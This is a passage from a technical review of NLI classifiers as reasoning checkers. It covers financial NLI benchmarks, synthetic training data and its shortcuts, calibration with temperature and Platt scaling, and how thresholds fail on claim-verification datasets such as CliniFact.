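| DeBERTa, off-the-shelf | 68.8 | 68.5 | 71.1 | 69.5 |
| BART, off-the-shelf | 70.0 | 70.2 | 76.0 | 72.1 |
| BART, fine-tuned | 73.9 | 74.1 | 74.4 | 74.2 |
| RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned | 70.3 | 69.1 | 69.8 | 69.8 |
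| FiLM, fine-tuned | 70.4 | 69.6 | 70.2 | 70.1 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 75.1 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 |

Both off-the-shelf classifiers did best on earnings calls, which the researchers attribute to the telephone conversations and speeches in MultiNLI. But informal language did not always help. BART scored 78.3 on hypotheses in the style of a financial textbook and only 60.7 on those in the style of social media.

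Fine-tuning on FinNLI improved performance less than in-domain training did for radiology or contracts. Magomere and colleagues report a gain of about 5 points, but this compares an off-the-shelf DeBERTa with a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large. Comparing the same BART model before and after fine-tuning shows a gain of only 2 points. It improved by about 4 points on reports and filings but lost 1.6 on earnings calls. Errors in Llama's labels may have limited the gain. Pretraining on financial text added just 0.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

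Among the language models, Llama 3.1 70B scored highest, at 78.6. The much smaller Phi-3.5-mini scored 74.7, about the same as the fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 71.8. The two FinMA models, which were fine-tuned on other financial tasks, scored only 23.2 and 29.5. The smaller one did worse than Llama 2, the model it was based on. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

Llama 3.1 70B would be a lenient checker. By the paper's counts, it labelled 41% of the neutral pairs as entailments. If it accepted only the pairs it called entailments, its recall would be 92% and its precision 74%. In a sample of its mistakes, 26% came from assuming something that the premise did not state, and another 44% involved ambiguous pairs.

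### Whether the test favours models trained on machine-written text

A classifier fine-tuned on FinNLI might do well because it has learned how language models write hypotheses, rather than anything about finance. Llama wrote all the training hypotheses and more than a third of the test hypotheses, so comparing test scores on hypotheses by different authors partly tests this. The scores are macro-F1 in percent.

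| System | GPT-4's pairs | Llama's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BART, off-the-shelf | 65.2 | 80.4 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on Llama's pairs | 77.5 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | 77.3 | 78.8 |

The fine-tuned classifier scored almost 6 points lower on Llama's pairs than on GPT-4's, which suggests that it did not mainly learn Llama's style. It may have scored lower because it also learned Llama's labelling mistakes. Some training pairs were labelled as entailments even though the hypothesis went slightly beyond the premise, and the experts had corrected such labels in the test set. Accepting such hypotheses would hurt the classifier's score less on GPT-4's pairs, 46% of which are entailments.

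Magomere and colleagues suggest that Llama's small advantage on its own pairs could reflect a preference for its own writing. However, the macro-F1 calculated from the paper's counts of Llama's answers is about 77 on GPT-4's pairs and 76 on Llama's, which reverses the order. The evidence for self-preference is therefore very weak.

These comparisons cannot rule out a general advantage for models trained on machine-written text, because no person wrote any of the test hypotheses. A classifier's results on the hypotheses alone would help, but the paper does not report them.

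### One synthetic dataset for many subjects

FinNLI's training pairs cover only finance. In *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) generated a broad dataset intended to prepare classifiers for material they had not seen. They gave a language model 18 sample texts from eight kinds of source, such as news and shopping reviews, and had it generate more kinds. From about 1,000 outputs, they chose 38 kinds of text, including recipes, legal documents, medical text and research abstracts. The model then wrote premises of each kind in two lengths, averaging 21 and 60 words.

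A second model, FLAN-PaLM 540B, read each premise and wrote a hypothesis followed by a label. The model chose the label itself, whereas FinNLI's prompt requested a hypothesis for each label. The researchers had trained it to do this on MultiNLI by adjusting only a short sequence of numbers placed before the prompt. This kept it from memorising MultiNLI's examples and preserved the balance of labels. Ordinary prompting did not produce good pairs, and a smaller model tended to copy part of the premise or just add a negation.

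The result was 684,929 pairs. In one, the premise is that Cinderella continued to be kind and helpful despite her family's cruelty, and the hypothesis is that she was very kind to everyone. The label is neutral because the premise doesn't establish that she was kind to everyone.

Three of the researchers labelled 500 pairs. At least two of them agreed on 490, and the generated label matched the majority on 80.4% of these. All three agreed on 344 pairs, and the generated label matched theirs on 89.5% of these. Magomere and colleagues average the two percentages to about 85%, compare that with FinNLI's 77%, and suggest that language models may be worse at generating data in specialised fields. But the difference is weak evidence that finance caused more labelling errors, because 80.4% is the fairer figure to compare with FinNLI's, and FinNLI's sample was deliberately harder.

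### Results on unseen tasks

Hosseini and colleagues trained T5 classifiers of three sizes and tested them on TRUE, a collection of 11 datasets of summaries, dialogue, factual claims and paraphrases. The classifiers had to detect texts inconsistent with their source. The measure is ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen consistent text scores higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. Guessing gives 50%, and the result doesn't depend on a classification threshold.

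| Training data | T5-small (60 million parameters) | T5-large (770 million) | T5-XXL (11 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 63.5 | 77.8 | 82.8 |
| ANLI | 51.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| WANLI | 65.2 | 79.7 | 83.7 |
| All three | 65.3 | 82.2 | 85.7 |
| Synthetic dataset | 72.1 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

Compared with the best single alternative, the synthetic data raised the average by 6.9 points for the small model, 3.3 for the large one and 2.0 for the largest. Compared with all three older datasets combined, it raised the largest model's average by only 0.06 points. The extra variety may help larger models less because they have learned more from pretraining. The amount of data does not explain the advantage over MultiNLI, since a MultiNLI-sized sample of the synthetic pairs gave similar results to the full set.

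The synthetic premises differ from MultiNLI's in both subject and length, and the experiment did not separate their effects. Many of TRUE's sources are long news articles, so training on paragraphs could account for part of the gain. The tasks are new to the classifier but not specialist, and none of them tests steps in an argument.

When a test set came from the same source as one of the older datasets, that dataset was usually still the best training data. On MultiNLI, the largest model scored 92.1% after training on MultiNLI and 91.8% after training on the synthetic pairs. On ANLI's harder pairs, it scored 73.4% after training on ANLI and 57.9% after training on the synthetic pairs. Adding the synthetic pairs to an older dataset often helped the two larger models slightly. But it lowered the small model's accuracy on ANLI from 48.3% to 37.9%, perhaps because a model that small could not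 learn both kinds of data.

The 490 pairs with human labels provide another check on whether classifiers trained on machine-written pairs have an advantage on machine-written tests. T5-small scored 77.1% on them after synthetic training and 75.3% after training on MultiNLI. The largest model scored 82.7% and 83.3% respectively. Both differences are within the margin of error, so there is little sign of an advantage. But the generator had learned the task from MultiNLI, which could explain why training on either dataset worked about equally well.

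### Shortcuts in machine-written pairs

The main objection to synthetic data is that language models produce repetitive text, so a classifier may learn the patterns in that text instead of inference. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, tested for such patterns by having three language models write pairs from the instructions given to SNLI's crowd workers. Classifiers given only the hypotheses labelled between 86% and 96% of the machine-written pairs correctly, compared with 72% for SNLI.

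A few words were enough to predict many of the labels. GPT-4 used "swimming" more than 16,000 times in about 134,000 training hypotheses, and 92% of the hypotheses containing the word were contradictions. If a third of all the hypotheses were contradictions, as the instructions required, about one contradiction in three mentioned swimming. A classifier that looked for only ten words scored above 60% on each model's hypotheses, but on SNLI it barely beat always choosing the most common label.

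Accurate labels do not prevent these shortcuts. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of a sample of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than the 92.7% for SNLI. Their study used a single prompt and no filter, so it probably overstates the shortcuts in more carefully built datasets. Some of the telltale words came from the examples in the prompt. The study shows that a classifier could ignore the premise, but not that one trained on both texts would.

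Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, tested that further step for a different shortcut, assuming entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. This works for most such pairs in MultiNLI but fails when the premise is "The lawyer was advised by the banker" and the hypothesis is "The lawyer advised the banker". In pairs that a Llama 2 model generated in the style of MultiNLI, 3.9% of entailments had this complete overlap, compared with 1.6% in MultiNLI.

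The researchers then fine-tuned classifiers on the synthetic pairs and tested them on HANS, a dataset built to expose such shortcuts. They expected scores to rise on MultiNLI and fall on HANS, but this happened clearly for only one of six starting models. Training on more of the original MultiNLI pairs still usually gave higher HANS scores. When they selected synthetic pairs in which overlap always meant entailment, accuracy on the misleading HANS pairs fell towards zero. The test could therefore detect a strong shortcut, and the ordinary synthetic data did not contain one strong enough to cause that collapse.

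The gains on TRUE also count against the objection. A classifier that had learned only the words its generator uses most often would have little advantage on summaries and dialogue from other sources. Shortcuts may still have reduced the gains.

### Matching the training pairs to the task

More recent work suggests that the difficulty and form of synthetic pairs can matter more than their subject. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 SNLI pairs, then repeated the training after replacing up to 500 pairs per label with machine-written ones. Average accuracy on easier unseen datasets rose by 2.6 to 3.7 points. Short synthetic pairs raised accuracy on SciTail, a dataset of school-science pairs, from 72.6% to 81.7%.

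Training on simple synthetic pairs slightly lowered accuracy on harder datasets. Pairs whose hypotheses depended on several parts of a four-sentence premise raised it by 1.3 points for GPT-4o-mini and 2.8 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but lowered it by 1.2 for Command R. Pairs generated for MultiNLI's own genres did no better on matched MultiNLI than short pairs on other subjects, with 87.8% accuracy compared with 87.9%.

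Tailored data worked much better when it also matched the form of the inputs. *Auto-GDA* (Leemann, Petridis and colleagues, 2024) adapted a DeBERTa classifier to check answers and summaries that language models had written from source documents. For each document, a language model wrote new supported and unsupported claims in the style of real, unlabelled ones. The method then paraphrased or shortened these claims, used an existing checker to estimate whether their labels were still right, and kept the most useful ones.

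Across four human-labelled test sets, the classifier's average ROC AUC rose from 70.8% to 87.8%. Fine-tuning on human-labelled examples gave 88.5%, and GPT-4o scored 88.3% but took almost ten times as long. Most of the improvement came from the first round of generated claims, which raised the average to 85.8% without paraphrasing or selection.

The score rose far more on the two question-answering sets (from 53.0% to 86.7% and from 64.5% to 92.5%) than on the two summary sets (by 5.5 and 0.7 points). The untuned classifier was close to guessing on one of the question-answering sets, where the premise combined a question with several retrieved passages in a fixed template. Much of its gain there may have come from learning that format.

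## Confidence scores and thresholds on new material

The ROC AUC values in the tests of synthetic data do not depend on a threshold, but a working checker needs one. A threshold chosen on one kind of text works on another only if a given score means the same thing on both. Otherwise the checker may accept far too many or too few steps, as the T5 classifier may have done on REVEAL's logic steps.

### Measuring calibration

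The usual measure of calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, is expected calibration error (ECE). It groups predictions into bins by confidence, compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = sum over all bins of (predictions in the bin / all predictions) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here is an invented example with 100 predictions in three bins:

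| Average confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.15 + 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.13, or 13 percentage points. The classifier is slightly underconfident in the first bin and overconfident in the other two.

A low ECE does not make a checker useful. If 80% of steps are valid, a checker that gives every step a score of 0.8 has an ECE of zero but does not distinguish valid steps from invalid ones. Many studies therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, which rises when a model is badly calibrated or separates the classes poorly.

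### Temperature scaling

The most common correction is temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw scores by a single number T before softmax turns them into probabilities. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. Researchers choose the T that makes the correct labels most probable overall on a set of labelled examples that the classifier did not train on.

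The sentence pair in the first section had raw scores of 3.1 for entailment, 0.8 for neutral and −1.2 for contradiction, which gave probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing the scores by T = 2 gives 1.55, 0.4 and −0.6, and the probabilities become 0.70, 0.22 and 0.08. Entailment is still the most likely label. Temperature scaling never changes the predicted label or the accuracy, because dividing all three scores by the same positive number keeps them in the same order.

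Scaling can change the result of a checker that uses a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the checker would accept this pair before scaling and reject it afterwards.

### From SNLI to MultiNLI

In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, an early study of how calibration changes on new material, Desai and Durrett (2020) trained classifiers on SNLI and tested them on both SNLI and MultiNLI. The table gives accuracy in percent and ECE in percentage points. For the last column, they fitted T on SNLI alone.

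| Classifier | Accuracy, SNLI | Accuracy, MultiNLI | ECE, SNLI | ECE, MultiNLI | ECE, MultiNLI, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 88.3 | 60.9 | 1.3 | 12.8 | – |
| BERT | 90.0 | 73.5 | 2.5 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| RoBERTa | 91.2 | 78.8 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 1.5 |

All three classifiers were well calibrated on SNLI and less so on MultiNLI, but pretraining made the decline smaller. ESIM, which has no language-model pretraining, had the lowest ECE on SNLI and the highest on MultiNLI. Scaling roughly halved the remaining calibration error for BERT and RoBERTa, and later training methods reduced it further. In *Calibration Meets Explanation*, Li, Hu and Chen (2022) penalized confident wrong predictions during training, and RoBERTa's ECE on MultiNLI fell to 1.6 points, or 1.0 after scaling.

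Scaling helped much less on two other tasks. For recognising paraphrases, the training pairs came from the question site Quora and the test pairs from Twitter. For choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, the training data was SWAG and the test data was HellaSWAG, which was built to exploit the weaknesses of pretrained models. The next table gives BERT's results on the test data and the temperatures that suited the training and test datasets.

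| Training and test data | Loss of accuracy | ECE | ECE, scaled | T for training dataset | T for test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, MultiNLI | 16.5 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 1.20 | 1.41 |
| Quora, Twitter | 2.6 | 8.5 | 7.2 | 1.34 | 2.91 |
| SWAG, HellaSWAG | 44.9 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 0.99 | 3.61 |

Scaling with a temperature of 0.99 barely changes the confidence scores, so it could not help on HellaSWAG, where BERT needed a temperature of 3.61. On the Twitter pairs, accuracy barely fell but expected calibration error was three times as high as on Quora, so a small loss of accuracy does not guarantee that confidence scores remain well calibrated.

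MultiNLI differs less from SNLI than clinical or legal reasoning does, because its crowd workers followed much the same procedure as SNLI's. A temperature fitted on SNLI may improve calibration on generated clinical or legal steps as little as the one fitted on SWAG did on HellaSWAG.

### Labels on which people disagree

Temperature scaling normally treats a single label as the correct answer for each example. If 60 out of 100 people call a pair an entailment and 40 call it neutral, the majority label is entailment, and fitting the temperature, T, to that label rewards a classifier for being certain. Dogah (2026) tested this effect in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* using ChaosNLI, which has 100 human judgements for each of a set of ambiguous pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI.

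Dogah fitted one temperature to single labels, as is usual, and another to the full spread of human judgements. The second temperature gave better Brier scores for all six combinations of language model and dataset, and for three image classifiers. For the language models, it was about 2.2 to 3.5 times as high as the first, so fitting to single labels had left them much too confident.

Disagreement is probably only one of the causes. The second temperature was fitted on half of the ChaosNLI pairs, and the first on a separate validation set that may have been easier. On the MultiNLI pairs, the first temperature gave an ECE of 15 to 24 points even against the majority labels, and the second reduced this to 4 or 5 points. A temperature fitted to majority labels on equally difficult pairs might have closed much of the gap. The models were also only 50% to 53% accurate on these pairs.

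Annotators often disagree about generated reasoning steps, as they did on REVEAL and SciHal. A checker tuned on majority votes could therefore be very confident about steps on which human experts disagree.

### A threshold tuned on SciFact

In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026) reused a threshold from one scientific dataset on another and got very poor results. They checked claims against research abstracts with an off-the-shelf DeBERTa classifier, which they describe as trained on MultiNLI, FEVER and ANLI.

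Their claims came from two datasets. SciFact pairs expert-written biomedical claims with abstracts that may support or contradict them. CliniFact, which Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A dataset for evaluating clinical research claims in large language models*, covers clinical trials. A program wrote its claims by filling a template with entries from a trial registry, producing sentences such as "Topiramate is Superior or Other to Placebo in terms of Percent Drinking Days". A claim's label is "not enough information" if the registry lists the abstract as background to the trial rather than as a report of its results. Neither dataset contains steps written by a language model.

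After some filtering, the labels were distributed very unevenly:

| Label | SciFact, for tuning | SciFact, for testing | CliniFact, for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 108 | 296 | 562 |
| Contradict | 58 | 152 | 0 |
| Not enough evidence | 0 | 0 | 1,025 |

For each claim, a search program picked the five most relevant sentences from the abstract, and the classifier compared each one with the claim. A rule then combined the five results into one verdict, using a threshold of 0.52, which had worked best on the 166 tuning claims.

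The classifier, which was trained on general text, had an accuracy of 74.3% on SciFact and 27.0% on CliniFact. Its macro-F1 on the two together was 0.316, compared with 0.794 for the small language model Qwen3 8B, which read the same sentences. Always answering "not enough evidence" would have scored 0.22. Most of the 47-point drop in accuracy between the datasets comes from something other than the change from biomedical research to clinical trials.

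### How the rule ignored neutral

The rule first adds up the entailment probabilities of the five sentences, giving more relevant sentences more weight, and does the same for the contradiction probabilities. It then calculates entailment's share of the two totals:

entailment share = entailment total / (entailment total + contradiction total)

The verdict is "support" if this share is at least 0.52, and "contradict" if contradiction's share is at least 0.52. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues deliberately left the neutral probability out of the formula. One sentence may clearly support a claim while the other four are about something else, and they did not want four neutral results to outweigh the one relevant result.

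But the two shares always add up to one, so the rule can return "not enough evidence" only when the entailment share is between 0.48 and 0.52, meaning the tiny amounts of entailment and contradiction are almost equal. It returned this label for only 47 of the 1,025 claims that should have received it.

One CliniFact claim shows the effect. Neutral made up 97% of the weighted probability, so the classifier had in effect found that the abstract did not settle the matter, which was correct. The remaining 3% consisted of about 1.65% entailment and 1.35% contradiction:

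0.0165 / (0.0165 + 0.0135) = 0.55

The verdict was "support" because 0.55 is above 0.52. The checker would have rejected the claim if it had chosen the most likely label or required an entailment probability of at least 0.5.

The checker wrongly labelled 978 claims "support" or "contradict" when the evidence was insufficient. For 61.5% of them (roughly 600), the classifier had correctly given neutral a probability above 90%, but the checker's labelling rule ignored it. Neutral may also have been the most likely label for some of the others. A rule that took neutral into account would have made errors too, because the classifier gave at least one supported claim a neutral probability of 96%.

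The tuning data made the problem hard to notice. None of the 166 claims was labelled "not enough evidence", so that answer was always an error, and tuning favoured a rule that almost never gave it. SciFact does include claims without evidence, but Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues had removed 110 of them from the tuning data because they had no label. They had also tried a rule that took the highest entailment and contradiction probabilities from any single sentence and required one of them to reach the threshold. That rule could have classified a claim as neutral, but it scored lower on the tuning set, with a macro-F1 of 0.645 against 0.724.

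The checker correctly labelled about 67% of the supported claims in SciFact and about 68% of those in CliniFact, so it recognised support about equally well in both datasets. Its accuracy fell on CliniFact mainly because two thirds of the claims there had a label that it could hardly ever give. The same rule probably inflated its accuracy on SciFact, where it never had to recognise missing evidence and where always answering "support" would have been right 66% of the time.

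However, the classifier also labelled 44% of the CliniFact claims without sufficient evidence as supported, so its verdicts separated the two groups only weakly. The experiment cannot show how much better the classifier would have done with a suitable rule.

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, provide separate evidence against leaving out neutral. They took claims from language models' answers and used a DeBERTa classifier trained on MultiNLI to test whether other answers to the same prompt entailed them, since a claim that a model repeats consistently is more likely to be true. In all ten combinations of model and dataset, the plain entailment probability separated true claims from false ones better than a score that left out neutral by dividing the entailment probability by the sum of the entailment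 and contradiction probabilities. For biographies written by GPT-4o-mini, an answer's average score correlated with its accuracy at 0.68 using the plain probability and 0.50 using the score without neutral.

### Why requiring agreement lowered the scores

Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues had hoped that combining the classifier with a language model would make the verdicts more reliable. Their combined system answered "support" or "contradict" only if both gave that answer, and otherwise answered "not enough evidence". This lowered the macro-F1 of all three language models they tested:

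| Language model | Alone | Combined with the classifier | Errors corrected | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.794 | 0.739 | 11 | 133 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.720 | 0.673 | 29 | 145 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.639 | 0.599 | 77 | 178 |

In most disagreements, the language model's label was "not enough evidence" and the classifier's was something else. The classifier had no effect on the combined label in these cases. It could only reject the language model's findings of support or contradiction. Since the classifier missed about a third of the supported claims, it rejected many correct labels.

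Accuracy fell most on SciFact, where it dropped by 17 to 19 points because "not enough evidence" was never correct. On CliniFact, it fell by 1 to 3 points. Someone who cares mainly about precision might still accept the veto for some models. With Llama, the veto raised the precision of "support" verdicts from 0.87 to 0.91 but lowered recall from 0.74 to 0.58. With Qwen, it brought almost no benefit, since precision stayed at 0.94 and recall fell from 0.63 to 0.49.

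### Classifiers trained with all three labels

A classifier can learn to recognise missing evidence if its training data includes examples of it. Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Claim Verification with Fine-Tuned NLI Models*, kept the claims that lacked evidence, about 36% of their pairs, when they fine-tuned a DeBERTa model on SciFact. The model took the whole title and abstract as one input, so it needed no rule to combine separate sentences.

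On 122 test pairs, the model had a weighted F1 of 88% and recognised 42 of the 44 claims without evidence. GPT-4 scored 81% with no worked examples. The test was small, and some abstracts may have appeared in both the training and test sets because the researchers divided the data by pair.

The model did much worse on HealthVer, a dataset that compares health claims from the web with research articles. Its weighted F1 fell to 44%, or 48% after the researchers added the SciFact test pairs to its training data. The version trained without those pairs correctly labelled 94% of the HealthVer claims without evidence, but only 25% of the supported claims and 15% of the contradicted ones. Fine-tuning had enabled the model to identify insufficient evidence in SciFact, but on HealthVer it used that label far too often, the opposite fault to the checker with the 0.52 threshold.

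A small classifier can do fairly well on CliniFact. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BioBERT on it and reached 80.2% accuracy, with 81.1% recall on claims without enough information. This accuracy is not directly comparable with that of Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues, who left out the label for inconclusive trials. When reviewers checked and corrected the test set, they agreed with only 80% of the automatic labels, and nobody made the same corrections to the rest of the dataset.

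### The share of valid steps

Even if a classifier works equally well on two kinds of material, the same threshold can give very different precision. Suppose that a checker accepts 80% of valid steps and 20% of invalid ones, whatever the subject. The table shows what happens to 1,000 steps as the share of valid steps changes:

| Share of valid steps | Valid steps accepted | Invalid steps accepted | Precision |
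|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 640 | 40 | 94% |
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 27% | 216 | 146 | 60% |
| 10% | 80 | 180 | 31% |

The first row has about the same share of valid steps as REVEAL's logic test, and the third has the same share as RDTE. In every row, recall is 80% and the checker rejects 80% of invalid steps. Only precision changes, because the checker wrongly accepts more steps when more of them are invalid.

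The same score implies a lower chance that a step is valid when a smaller share of the material is valid. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on material where half of the steps are valid, so that 80% of steps with a score of 0.8 are valid, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 27% of the steps in the new material are valid and nothing else has changed, those odds are multiplied by 27/73, or about 0.37. They fall to about 1.5 to 1, so a step with a score of 0.8 has only about a 60% chance of being valid. A step would need a score of about 0.92 to have an 80% chance.

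Temperature scaling can't make this correction. For a score between 0 and 1, it moves every value towards 0.5 or away from it, while a smaller share of valid steps requires all scores to move down. A related method, Platt scaling, can do this because it multiplies the log-odds of each score by one number and adds another:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

Changing b moves all scores in the same direction, but to choose its value the user needs labelled steps from the new material, or at least a good estimate of how many steps are valid.

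### Recalibrating on a few new labels

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compared these corrections for LLM judges that gave each answer a probability of being correct. The answers came from eight areas, including school mathematics, programming and summaries. The researchers fitted a correction in one area and tested it in another, which gave 448 combinations for their eight main judges. They compared the results with corrections fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new area. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement.

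| Correction | Labelled answers used | Change in Brier score | Combinations made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 24 from the old area | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | 24 from the old area | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling, adjusted for the estimated share of correct answers | 24 from the old area | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new area | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new area | −0.136 | 12% |

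Sixteen labels from the new area were more useful than 24 from the old one. Temperature scaling did better than the more flexible Platt scaling, probably because Platt scaling has two parameters, which are hard to fit reliably with so few labels. The third method, which estimates the share of correct answers from unlabelled scores, helped in a simulation where only that share changed. It made about half of the real combinations worse, so the areas must have differed in other ways too.

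The difference in a judge's accuracy between two areas was a poor predictor of whether a correction would carry over. Its correlation with the change in the Brier score after Platt scaling was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 when the judges assessed another model's answers. Afrin and Shihab also prove that accuracy cannot determine whether a correction will carry over. In their example, a judge scores half of the answers 0.25 and half 0.75. These scores match the true rates in one area, but the rates are reversed in another, so answers scored 0.25 are correct 75% of the time. Half of the answers are correct in each area, but the calibration error is zero in the first and 50 points in the second.

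Better probabilities did not always lead to better decisions. When the researchers fitted Platt scaling on all the other areas together and accepted answers scoring at least 0.5, the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%, and the average decision loss rose from 0.507 to 0.728. Temperature scaling would not have changed these decisions, because it never moves a score across 0.5. The threshold therefore needs its own check on labelled examples after recalibration.

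The study is limited evidence about reasoning steps because it assessed whole answers, most of the judges were small, and each test used only 24 answers. The averages are more reliable than any single comparison.

### Calibration on machine-written text

No published study appears to have measured how well calibrated an inference classifier is on human-labelled steps of generated reasoning. The closest results are for single answers and claims, or for other kinds of checkers.

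Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, turned each question and a model's answer into a statement and used a RoBERTa classifier to test whether the source text entailed it. Trained only on MultiNLI, the classifier accepted 82.5% of the correct answers to answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 and rejected 78.5% of the answers to unanswerable ones. Across five datasets, one of them biomedical, its entailment probability was a poor guide to which answers were correct. After training on pairs made from another question-answering dataset, it did about as well as the answering model's own confidence. Combining the two scores worked better still. When the system answered only the 20% of questions it was most confident about, its F1 rose from 81.6 to 87.1. These results measure how well the scores rank answers, not whether an answer scored 0.8 has an 80% chance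 of being correct.

Bouchard and colleagues measured expected calibration error (ECE) on their claims, and few of their scoring methods had an error below 10 points. They conclude that the scores are useful for ranking and filtering claims but not as probabilities. But their labels record whether a claim is true according to Wikipedia, while the classifier estimates whether another answer entails it. A model can repeat the same false claim in every answer, so even a perfectly calibrated inference classifier could have a high ECE in this test.

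*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) describes a checker that scores an answer by the share of its checked claims that pass. These scores were too high on average, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 11.1 points on 484 answers, which Platt scaling reduced to 6.0. They were still better calibrated than the language models' own stated confidence, with an ECE of 9.3 points compared with 13.9 on the same answers.

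Process reward models score individual steps, usually in mathematics, but many estimate the chance that the solution will eventually succeed, not whether the latest step follows. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that they consistently overestimated this chance, especially for weaker models, and that standard corrections worked poorly on competition problems harder than the ones used to fit them. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, improved calibration with a more elaborate correction, but only for reward models that already ranked solutions reliably.

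Li, Burre and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed figures for reasoning steps in a specialist field. Their system, *EviGen*, uses patient records to predict outcomes such as death within a year, and explains its predictions. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B checks each step of the explanation. To train and test this checker, they used GPT-4o-mini to insert errors into otherwise sound explanations, for example by changing a number or inventing a finding.

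The checker ranked the steps very well, with a ROC AUC of 97.8%, but its raw probabilities were poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 78 points. Platt scaling reduced the ECE to 2.8 points. With the fitted slope of about 1.65 and intercept of about 10.4, a raw probability of 0.2% corresponded to an even chance that a step was sound. The typical sound step had a raw probability of about 1%, so a threshold of 0.5 on the raw scores would have rejected nearly all sound steps. The final ECE may be slightly too low, because the researchers fitted the correction on the same 200 patients they used to measure it.

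The planted errors were also much easier to find than natural ones. In another test, a language model wrote ten explanations for each of 300 patients, with no errors planted, and the checker ranked them. An LLM judge found the reasoning consistent in 56.7% of the top-ranked explanations and 42.3% of the bottom-ranked ones, but the share did not fall steadily from rank to rank. Nobody labelled the individual steps in this test, so it is unknown whether the corrected probabilities were still accurate.
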